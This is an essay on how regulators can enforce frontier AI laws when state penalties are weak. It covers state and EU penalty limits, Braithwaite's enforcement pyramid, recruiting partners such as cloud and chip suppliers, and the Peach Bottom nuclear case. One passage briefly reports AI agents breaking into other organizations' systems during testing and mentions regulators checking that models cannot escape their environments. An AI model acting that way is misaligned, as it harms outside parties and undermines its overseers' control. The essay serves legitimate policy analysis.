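# Enforcing AI rules through third parties when state sanctions are weak

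## Why state sanctions on AI developers can be too weak

Governments enforce most rules on companies with their own sanctions, such as warnings, fines, orders to change a product and, in the most severe cases, withdrawal of permission to operate. When those sanctions are too weak to change what a company does, a regulator can get outsiders the company depends on, such as its suppliers, customers, insurers and investors, to apply pressure. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, proposed this in 2005 for developing countries facing powerful firms, building on an idea from his co-author Peter Drahos. Most of the governments that now regulate AI developers (the companies that train AI models) are much richer, but some face a similar problem.

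California's SB 53, for example, is a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident owes at most $1 million per violation (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported that November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

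### The enforcement pyramid

How much a small penalty matters depends on what else the regulator can do. The best-known account of how a regulator's options fit together is the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite restated it with weak states in mind in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005). Punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire, and an inspector often cannot tell in advance which will work on a particular firm. Under the pyramid, the regulator therefore tries the responses in order, starting with the cheapest and most respectful, and moves up only when one fails.

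The base of the pyramid is persuasion. The regulator assumes the firm is a virtuous actor, willing to comply once it understands the problem, so the two discuss what went wrong and agree on a repair. If persuasion fails, Braithwaite thinks the usual reason is that the firm is a rational actor that has weighed the gains from breaking the law against the likely losses. The regulator then moves to deterrence, raising penalties until the firm is better off complying. Some firms still do not comply, often because they are unable to. Braithwaite's example is a nuclear power plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge to run the plant safely, a problem that fines cannot fix. The response to this incompetent or irrational actor is incapacitation: the manager loses the job or, if the whole management is not up to the task, the company loses its licence. The apex of the pyramid is the heaviest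 sanction available.

Braithwaite presumes that the regulator should try dialogue first, even for a breach that endangers thousands of people, unless there are compelling reasons to skip it. The layers therefore do not correspond to how serious the offence is. Once a firm has put things right, the regulator moves back down the layers, which is called de-escalation. He supports this order partly with a 1996 study by Paternoster and Simpson, who asked MBA students whether they would commit four types of corporate crime. Among students who held personal moral codes, those codes predicted compliance better than calculations about sanctions did, though the sanctions mattered too. The study measured students' intentions, which are weak evidence of how a large company behaves under commercial pressure.

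Persuasion at the base of the enforcement pyramid relies on the severe sanctions at the apex, even when nobody uses them. In Braithwaite's illustration, an inspector imposes no penalty for a first offence but explains that she will have to shut down the production line if the company slips back. The manager agrees, and both sides then regard a later shutdown as fair. A firm that believes the threat will also accept considerable expense to avoid a shutdown, such as compensating victims or paying for a new compliance system. Braithwaite says this makes punishment cheap for the state, because firms mostly punish themselves.

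A low maximum penalty limits what a regulator can obtain by negotiation. Suppose F is the heaviest penalty the regulator can impose and p is the chance that it will do so. A firm that weighs only the cost of a remedy, C, against the expected penalty will agree to the remedy only if C is less than p × F. If F is $1 million, such a firm will refuse any remedy that costs more than $1 million, even if the penalty is certain. Real developers have other reasons to comply, including conviction, reputation and the risk of lawsuits, so a small penalty does not make a law useless, but the law then depends heavily on those other reasons.

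### Four kinds of weakness

The state's most severe sanction can be too weak for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest is that the statute caps the penalty at an amount the firm can ignore, which only legislators can change.

A regulator may also be able to impose a large fine but have no way to enforce it. If a foreign company has no office, staff or bank account in the country, an order to pay may have little effect.

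Regulators can also lack expert staff. Braithwaite observes that factory inspectors in a poor state may be able to check that a dangerous machine has a guard, but are less likely to have the analytic resources to assess a "safety case", a company's own plan for operating safely. Frontier AI laws rely on similar documents. Weak enforcement can even do harm. Braithwaite cites research in which hardened tax cheats learned from audits how much they could get away with. But good staff can repay their cost many times over. He credits Australia's enforcement against international profit shifting with recovering a billion dollars in avoided tax for every million spent.

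Severe sanctions can also be too weak if the state is unlikely to impose them. A penalty can be politically impossible because a powerful ally would retaliate, or too drastic because it would hurt the many people who rely on the product. Firms can see this too, so they will discount the threat.

In the algebra above, a low maximum fine limits F, and the other three weaknesses reduce p. A government that raises its maximum fine without hiring anyone to investigate may gain very little.

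### The American states

California chose its low maximum penalty after considering higher ones. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the cut to $1 million among the bill's amendments.

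Amendments to New York's law cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, and that its law takes effect on the same day as New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version before final passage, has the same penalty limits. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this duty begins in 2028. Of the three states, only California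 can therefore penalize a developer under its frontier law in December 2026.

The New York and Illinois texts contain one provision that resembles a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessments. Anthropic took in $1,000 about every half second in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size could go a year without filing and owe less than three minutes' revenue in daily penalties. The disclosure sections give the state agencies no power to take a model offline, so they do not provide for incapacitation in Braithwaite's sense.

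Developers also write the frameworks that they can be penalized for breaking. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal standards, criticizes this arrangement in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, saying that the state laws were necessary steps but do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. The risk of penalties also gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise less.

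The states' sanctions do have some strengths. The penalties apply per violation, so they can add up. They also weigh more on smaller companies. A $1 million penalty is about 17 hours of revenue for a developer at New York's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's act leaves duties under other laws intact, and published frameworks give outsiders something to hold a company to. The sanctions are also mild enough that no official should hesitate to use them, so the states' main problem is probably not that sanctions are politically impossible to impose.

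Whether the states will have enough staff is harder to judge. New York will charge large developers for the running costs of its new AI office, which should help, and the Illinois text has a similar fee. States can reach the leading American developers with little difficulty, but an attorney general who wins a judgment against a developer abroad still has to find assets to collect from. In California, only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, and the New York and Illinois texts both state that they create no private right of action. If the attorney general is busy or reluctant, injured people cannot bring the case themselves under these statutes.

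### The European Union

The EU allows much larger fines. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for providers of the most advanced ones. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but older models generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

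The AI Office's powers also form a pyramid. As Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can start by demanding documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can then require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the later steps, it may open a structured dialogue. If the provider then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This last option comes close to the self-punishment that Braithwaite had in mind.

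Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion. Anthropic's maximum fine depends heavily on timing, because the law uses turnover from the financial year before the fine. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of 2025, a fine imposed in late 2026 could not exceed roughly $170 million, less than a day of revenue at the company's current rate. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover, and third-quarter revenue alone puts that maximum above $500 million. California would need to penalize more than 500 separate violations to reach that amount.

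| Maximum penalty | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation (from 2027) | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, missing disclosure statement (from 2027) | $1,000 a day | half a second per day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover | 11 days, at that year's average |

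(The state rows use Anthropic's average revenue in the third quarter of 2026.)

The threat of these powers may have had some effect before they existed. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised cybersecurity concerns. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. Anthropic shared the model in June after months of requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This sequence fits the theory that persuasion works better when a regulator can escalate to severe sanctions, though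 Anthropic may have had other reasons to agree.

Since August the AI Office has moved from cooperation towards formal enforcement. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and dates the first formal requests to 24 August. On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Regnier told reporters that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it is new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According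 to Constantin's (2026) account of that report, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The EU's main weaknesses are staffing and politics. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office gained 38 people when enforcement began. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists now supports the office, which should ease the shortage of expertise somewhat.

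The political problem may be harder to fix. Most of the companies that would face the largest fines are American, and McNeil reports that recent EU antitrust fines on US technology firms have irked President Donald Trump. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. A 3% fine on a leading American developer could therefore cost Europe far more than it brings in, and a recall would also cut off European businesses that use the model. The Commission might still do either, but a developer's lawyers would be right to put the probability well below 100%.

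The EU can more easily sanction developers that do business in Europe. Its powers apply wherever a provider has its headquarters, and the AI Office expects providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is harder to sanction because it has no establishment in the EU.

Apart from these four weaknesses, the law may not apply at all. The summer's break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it asks in its requests whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. If the lawyers are right, the size of the fine is irrelevant to such incidents.

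### Federal pressure in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to these frontier laws, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, is using its general power against unfair or deceptive practices to investigate AI developers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

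Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the agency normally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. But an order can change more of how a business operates than a modest fine does, and Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The problem of reach hardly arises here because the two companies are American.

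The federal government may already be using a more drastic sanction. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI names no model and is arguing for a statute that would replace this practice, so its statement is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the statement is accurate, the federal government has a sanction that matters far more to a frontier developer than California's $1 million penalty. Anthropic's revenue averaged $185 million a day in the third quarter. A blocked release would not stop sales of existing models, but even a short delay to an important new one could cost a developer more than any penalty in the state laws.

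Such a power would still fit poorly into an enforcement pyramid. In Braithwaite's pyramid, firms stay near the base because they can see the steps above them and know that the regulator will ease its sanctions if they reform. A developer that does not know the criteria cannot tell which conduct would trigger a block or end one. It has good reason to please the officials involved, which may or may not mean following any published safety rule. ARI instead proposes an emergency power with criteria set by statute. Named senior officials would hold the power, and their orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

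The officials who enforce the state laws also cannot use an informal federal block. A California attorney general who wants more than $1 million of leverage over a violation has to find someone else with influence over the developer. Braithwaite's pyramid of network partners was designed for this situation.

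## How a weak regulator escalates by recruiting partners

Networked escalation means raising the pressure on a firm by recruiting more outside parties instead of imposing a heavier state penalty. The idea grew out of Braithwaite's earlier work with Drahos on who actually regulates global business.

### Origins

Braithwaite and Drahos concluded from interviews for *Global Business Regulation* (2000) that the major global accounting firms were the most important regulators of corporate fraud and accounting standards in developing economies. Most securities regulators there had little capacity to set standards, let alone enforce them. Braithwaite notes that rich countries once depended on private regulators too. In the United States in the 1920s, accountants and privately run stock exchanges did the important work of regulating companies and securities. He infers that a developing country might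 be able to govern through networks without first building a strong regulatory state.

The book also showed that powerful actors have conflicting interests, so a weak party can sometimes enrol one (get it to act) against another. For example, an environmental group in a poor country might get the European Union to press an American company.

Drahos supplied much of the vocabulary of nodal governance, an approach that studies who influences events without assuming that the state is in charge. Holley and Shearing's *A nodal perspective of governance* describes a node as a site where people combine knowledge and resources to influence events. A node can be a ministry, a company, a charity or a small part of any of these. In *Intellectual property and pharmaceutical markets*, Drahos (2004) applied this approach to the drug industry. He described the most powerful nodes, which he called super-structural,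 as the command centres of networked governance.

Strong companies, including drug companies, had recruited partners successfully before Braithwaite recommended the technique to weak states. Between 1986 and 1993, more than a hundred states negotiated TRIPS, a trade agreement that spread American standards of intellectual property protection. A small number of corporations, including Pfizer, had promoted the agreement by recruiting ever wider circles of allies. The Australian National University's list of Drahos's articles includes another from 2004 on the "nodally co-ordinated enforcement pyramid" of intellectual property owners.

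Braithwaite cites a draft paper on traditional knowledge that Drahos prepared for the Commonwealth Secretariat, not the article on drug markets, as the source for Drahos's part in the idea. Braithwaite published his 2005 paper as an article in 2006.

### Adding partners step by step

Braithwaite draws networked escalation as a pyramid with four levels. At the base, the state relies on businesses to regulate themselves. When self-regulation fails, the state recruits two partners from outside government to press the business to comply. If it still does not comply, the state adds two more partners at each of the next two levels, for a total of six at the top.

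The partners can be campaign groups, industry associations, professions, international organizations or agencies of other states. A developing country's aviation regulator might enlist the US Federal Aviation Administration against an airline that flouts safety standards. Its health regulator might ask the US Food and Drug Administration to audit unsafe trials of a new drug.

The diagram shows how many partners the regulator has, but not what each can do to the firm. Six partners that the firm can ignore add less pressure than one that supplies something the firm cannot replace. Braithwaite covers this better in an earlier passage, from 2004, that Holley and Shearing quote. He writes that weak actors with "only puny sanctions" can keep enrolling others "of increasingly greater clout".

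Braithwaite's second diagram replaces the state with a human rights group in a developing country. The target can be a company that abuses human rights or a government that fails to stop the abuse. The group starts by relying on self-regulation, then names and shames the target on its own. If that fails, it brings in Human Rights Watch and the US embassy. At the top it adds Amnesty International, the EU embassy, UN human rights agencies and an investigative journalist. Braithwaite thinks such a group may be a more effective regulator than a predatory state, partly because the group wants to work with international organizations and the state does not.

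In the last diagram, only X and Y are nodal actors, meaning they have enough ties to others to escalate in this way. The rest may care just as much about the violation, but they do not know enough potential partners to keep recruiting. Legal authority alone does not make a regulator a nodal actor. A state attorney general who has never dealt with a developer's main suppliers or insurers would have to build those relationships first, preferably before a crisis.

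### Paying whistleblowers to sue

Braithwaite's other remedy for a weak state is to pay private citizens to enforce the law. Under *qui tam* laws, a whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. The English state relied heavily on these suits in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when it had little capacity to enforce its own laws, but widespread abuses later discredited the practice.

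The modern American version, under the False Claims Act, covers fraud against the federal government and screens cases better. Whistleblowers must first offer the case to the Department of Justice. If the department takes the case and wins, the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery. Braithwaite puts the share at 30% if the department declines and the whistleblower wins alone. The department therefore has a reason to take strong cases, and a whistleblower's lawyers have a reason to be cautious about cases it rejects. Braithwaite reports that these suits recovered more than $12 billion between 1986 and 2003. Most of the whistleblowers were middle or senior managers at the company they sued, so they knew things an outside inspector would struggle to find out.

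*Qui tam* would not solve California's problem with low penalties. Even if legislators let whistleblowers sue under the state's frontier AI law, a whistleblower who received a quarter of the $1 million maximum penalty would get $250,000, a modest reward for a senior employee who may be risking a career. Whistleblowers could still make a penalty more likely by revealing violations that the attorney general would otherwise miss.

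### What makes a partner useful

Legal scholars had studied how to choose partners well before Braithwaite drew his pyramid. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold third parties, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers, liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have prevented.

Kraakman gave four conditions for relying on gatekeepers:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
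- Gatekeepers do not already have enough private incentive to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

A low statutory maximum can help satisfy the first condition. The third is often harder to meet. A partner is most useful when the firm cannot quickly replace it. For example, if one accountant refuses to approve a company's books and another agrees the next day, the refusal has achieved little.

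Partners may also have difficulty detecting violations. A supplier may be able to cut off a developer immediately but not know whether the developer has followed its safety framework. In that case, the regulator has to establish the violation itself and rely on the supplier only for pressure.

Several partners together may do better than one. Business deals often involve lawyers, investment bankers and accountants, who can all influence what a company discloses. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2010) published an argument for treating them as an interacting web of protection instead of assuming each could stop wrongdoing alone.

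Regulators also have to choose how to enrol a partner. Van Loo (2020) divides third-party enforcement into independent, encouraged and mandated forms. The mandated form is the most forceful because it imposes a legal duty. Under the mandates Van Loo examines in *The New Gatekeepers*, firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and must pressure or punish any that break the rules. He considers mandates promising for regulators short of resources, though a badly designed one could give private firms a lot of unaccountable power.

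Liability leaves the partner more choice, since the partner can either act or risk paying for the harm. A formal notice can increase that risk by making it harder for the partner to plead ignorance. Governments can also write into their own contracts that a supplier will lose public work if it keeps dealing with a violator.

A simple request is quick and needs no new law, but the partner can usually refuse without consequence. Some officials therefore hint at trouble for partners that do not cooperate. Informal government pressure on a private party to act against someone else is called jawboning.

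Publicity can reach customers and investors with whom the regulator has no direct contact. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, describes British oversight bodies, including the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, that had no formal power to punish the public bodies they oversaw. They gave advice, sometimes issued warnings, and then used the media to name and shame. Scott calls this an "imperfect invention", made out of necessity. It worked on organizations that feared bad publicity, and it depended on privately owned media to report the story. He has no doubt that, other things being equal, a regulator with more stringent sanctions is better placed.

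### A simple model

Partners add a second term to the earlier condition that C must be less than p × F. The extended model is an illustration and does not come from Braithwaite or Drahos. A firm that cares only about money will comply if

C < pF + Σ qᵢLᵢ

As before, C is the cost of compliance, and p and F are the chance and size of the state sanction. For each partner i, qᵢ is the chance that it acts if the firm refuses to comply, and Lᵢ is the loss it would then cause. The symbol Σ sums the expected losses from all the partners.

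Suppose compliance costs $100 million and the state has a 50% chance of imposing a $1 million sanction. The first partner has a 20% chance of causing a $200 million loss, for an expected loss of $40 million. The second has a 30% chance of causing a $300 million loss, for an expected loss of $90 million.

| Who is pressing the firm | Expected loss from refusing | Does the firm comply? |
|---|---|---|
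| State only | $0.5 million | No |
| State and first partner | $40.5 million | No |
| State and second partner | $90.5 million | No |
| State and both partners | $130.5 million | Yes |

The state's own sanction makes up less than half a percent of the total. Raising it tenfold, to $10 million, would add only $4.5 million to the expected loss, while raising the first partner's chance of acting from 20% to 25% would add $10 million. With numbers like these, an official's time is better spent persuading partners than lobbying for a somewhat larger fine.

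The regulator also needs both partners in this example, and the firm will refuse if the second partner's chance of acting falls below about 20%. Adding the losses together assumes that they do not overlap. If the first partner's withdrawal would already halt the firm's business, the second's would add much less to its losses.

Partners' decisions must also depend on whether the firm complies. Suppose the second partner has a 30% chance of leaving if the firm refuses, but a 15% chance of leaving even if it complies. Complying then reduces the chance of losing that partner by only 15 percentage points. The expected loss that the firm would avoid by complying falls from $130.5 million to $85.5 million, and the firm refuses. De-escalation therefore matters in a networked pyramid too, because a firm gains little by reforming if its partners will stay away regardless.

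A partner will act only if it expects to lose more by refusing than by acting. For example, a supplier might lose $30 million in profit by dropping a developer. If keeping the developer carries a 10% chance of a $200 million liability, the expected cost is $20 million, so the supplier will keep it. If a formal notice raises that chance to 20%, the expected cost rises to $40 million and the supplier will drop the developer. A regulator can also reduce the business a supplier would lose by acting if it imposes the same duty on all competing suppliers, so that the developer cannot move to a rival.

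Nobody knows these probabilities with any precision. Even so, the model helps to identify what to look for in actual cases.

### Peach Bottom

In one well-documented case, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) took its complaints about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to the board of the company that ran it. American utilities had set up INPO after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) presents the industry's self-regulation after that accident as a surprising success.

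The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates nuclear plants but has no legal authority over their owners. That authority belongs to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO relies on peer pressure and on getting utilities to share experience, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Peer pressure can be strong. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one industry executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

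At Peach Bottom, that pressure was not enough for several years. INPO's evaluators found declining performance in December 1984 and told the top two executives of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which operated the plant. A year later they rated Peach Bottom in INPO's lowest category. The executives were defensive, and many of the problems continued. State fines did not fix them either. After three earlier penalties, the NRC issued a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for numerous operator errors.

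The NRC ordered a shutdown on 31 March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Some of the information came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They had told management first, without success. The shutdown cost the utility $58 million in 1987, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). That is about $211,000 a day, slightly more than the whole penalty of June 1986.

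Senior managers continued to present the problem as lying with the plant's operators, not the corporate organization. In August 1987, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told a committee of the utility's board that the company's basic approach to managing nuclear operations had not changed. He predicted that improvements under its recovery plan would probably not last. In October, NRC staff put off further review of the plan, partly because it did not address the company's past inability to identify its own problems.

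Pate escalated on 11 January 1988 with a 12-page letter to the committee's chairman. He wrote that the company had held operators and plant managers accountable, but apparently nobody in the corporate organization. He thought that moving the same managers into new positions would not be enough and that the company needed to bring in more outsiders. He provided copies for every director and asked the company to share the letter with its nuclear insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. The utility's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. Austin (1988) wrote that he believed it raised "no new substantive issues".

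Four days later, the company announced that Austin would retire early. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (Linville, 1988) described this as a response to INPO's letter. In March, the Philadelphia Electric Company announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations. James Everett would retire as chairman and chief executive after the annual meeting in April but remain on the board.

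Pate's campaign closely resembles networked escalation. He began with the executives, went above them to the board, and then tried to involve the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator. INPO was the nodal actor, and the state was one of the partners it recruited.

It is less certain how much of the change INPO caused. Linville wrote within days of the announcement and worked for the agency overseeing the plant, so his explanation carries some weight, but he did not take part in the board's deliberations. Other pressure was also building. Pennsylvania petitioned for a hearing on Peach Bottom on 22 January, according to an NRC transcript, and the shutdown was still costing the company money every day. The letter probably affected at least the timing of Austin's departure, but the board might eventually have replaced its executives without it.

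Peach Bottom does not show that partners can replace a strong state. INPO had pressed the same executives for more than two years before the shutdown, and they had kept their jobs. The leadership changed only after the NRC closed the plant and the company needed to convince the agency that it could operate safely. Russell (1988), the agency's regional administrator, wrote that the commission itself would make the final decision on restart. In the model's terms, the state sanction was already large and certain. INPO's criticism also became riskier to ignore, because the officials who would decide on restart could now read it.

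INPO gave the directors a detailed argument, from experts in their own industry, that the executives advising them were part of the problem; the shutdown had not done this in nine months. The best reading is that a partner can direct the pressure from a severe state sanction towards the people who can fix the problem.

The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill took a similar view when it considered whether the oil industry should have its own INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission pointed out that neither industry can operate without government permission. It saw self-policing as a supplement to strong government regulation. One of its co-chairs made the same point to reporters, according to Claims Journal.

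Frontier AI developers are also few, which should make peer pressure easier to organize. But the state sanctions backing an INPO for AI would vary widely, from the threat of a recall in Europe to a penalty of only $1 million per violation in California.

INPO has also had failures since Peach Bottom, even with the NRC behind it. Lochbaum (2008) points out that INPO's standards are considerably higher than the NRC's rules, so a plant that breaks the rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards. He argues that if INPO's enforcement worked, plants would recover before they broke the rules. He cites Davis-Besse in Ohio and D. C. Cook in Michigan, which both had outages of more than a year. His test is demanding, since it counts every serious decline as a failure and leaves out declines that INPO stopped, but these cases are still good evidence that peer pressure is unreliable.

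A partner can also give the state a reason to do less. In 1982 the NRC reduced one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar evaluations. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the agency was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's reports were not public, so the public lost information about potential safety problems.

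### Criticisms and evidence

Several scholars have a more general version of this worry about nodal governance. According to Holley and Shearing, they object that it treats the state as one node among many and neglects its special authority. Governments that act on that view may weaken public institutions and give influence to private bodies of uncertain legitimacy.

Holley and Shearing reply by citing Drahos's work on patent offices. Weak offices in developing countries have trouble competing with multinational companies on their own, but they can enrol outsiders to help examine patent applications. In this example, networking strengthens a state institution by adding expertise, but a regulator that lacks a credible sanction needs a different kind of help.

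Companies can recruit partners too, and Braithwaite concedes that the networks of campaign groups and state regulators are often tiny compared with corporate ones, even in rich countries. He argues that weak actors can still gain by joining forces and exploiting disagreements among the strong. This is sensible advice for a weak regulator, since the alternative is to wait for more power of its own, but it gives little reason to expect the regulator to win. Few regulators could recruit a partner to match a US president who threatens tariffs, as Trump did over the EU's Google fine.

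Braithwaite argues that escalation by both sides can be useful. In his example, a trade union can call on a labour ministry and international campaigners, while the employer can call on industry associations and business-friendly agencies. If each side can seriously hurt the other, both have a reason to negotiate. The argument depends on the sides being fairly evenly matched, because an employer with much stronger allies may outlast the union.

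The members of a network may also agree with each other too readily. The political scientist Rod Rhodes told Braithwaite that policy networks can become a form of political oligopoly, which favours some interests and excludes others. Braithwaite acknowledges this danger and hopes that rival networks will restrain each other.

Lawyers object that responsive regulation treats similar violations differently, because the response depends on how a firm behaves afterwards. Scott thinks regulators can largely answer this by publishing their enforcement policies and practices. Publishing them works less well when private partners apply the pressure. A regulator can publish the conditions under which it will contact a firm's suppliers, but each supplier will still decide for itself what to do.

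Direct evidence on networked escalation is limited. In 2005, Braithwaite offered several of its central claims as hypotheses for further research. His website lists studies he regards as evidence for responsive regulation, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and more than 100 working papers from a research centre on tax. These studies concern responsive regulation in general and do not isolate the effect of adding partners. Evidence for the networked version comes more from individual cases, which may be unrepresentative because successful campaigns tend to attract more attention.

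A better test would compare violations where regulators recruited partners with similar violations where they did not. Researchers would need to find out whether each partner acted, whether it would have acted anyway and whether the firm then changed its conduct. Braithwaite expected results to vary with the type of firm. He thought national campaign groups could sometimes help a state regulate national companies, but that global corporations would be much harder to regulate and would require international groups, foreign agencies and the corporations' own auditors.

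## Cloud providers and chip suppliers

AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train models and run them for customers. They rent it from cloud providers, buy chips for their own data centres, or do both. Either kind of supplier can withhold something a developer would struggle to replace.

Cloud providers and chip suppliers differ mainly in how quickly they can hurt a developer. A cloud provider keeps control of the machines it rents out, so it can cut a customer off within days. A chip supplier gives up control at the sale, and the chips keep working for years, so a refusal to sell more hurts the developer only when it next wants to expand.

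A developer in a fast-growing industry may expand again soon. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips, half of them rented from one cloud provider, and buys another 10,000 every month from one chip supplier. The table shows how many chips it would have if either supplier withdrew and it found no replacement.

| | Now | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither withdraws | 100,000 | 130,000 | 160,000 | 220,000 |
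| Cloud provider withdraws | 50,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 | 170,000 |
| Chip supplier refuses new orders | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The chip refusal does no harm to this developer on the first day, but after five months it does more damage than the cloud cutoff. A regulator facing an imminent danger would want the cloud provider's help. In a year-long dispute, the chip supplier could matter more, provided the refusal also covers cloud providers that would buy chips and rent them to the same developer.

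### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It compares the providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

One role is security, which means helping to protect models from theft and large deployments from attack. Developers have little reason to object, since this protects their property. It doesn't pressure them to follow the rules, but it supports the other roles, because nobody can cut off a thief who runs a stolen model elsewhere.

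As record keepers, providers would store high-level information about who used how much computing. Investigators could use this information after an incident to trace the people responsible. As verifiers, providers would check customers' identities and whether certain activities match what the customers have reported. For example, a provider could notice that a developer had used enough computing to train a very large model but had not reported one to the government.

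For a regulator with weak sanctions, a cloud provider's most important role is enforcement. The provider would restrict a customer's access to computing power, refuse to deploy a model that lacks a required licence, or shut down a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

### What a provider can see

Cloud providers already have billing details and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to develop ways of telling what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computing it uses. Traffic patterns should help, because training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data with each other for weeks, while traffic to a model that serves the public rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

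The amount of computing is the easier part to estimate:

total operations ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

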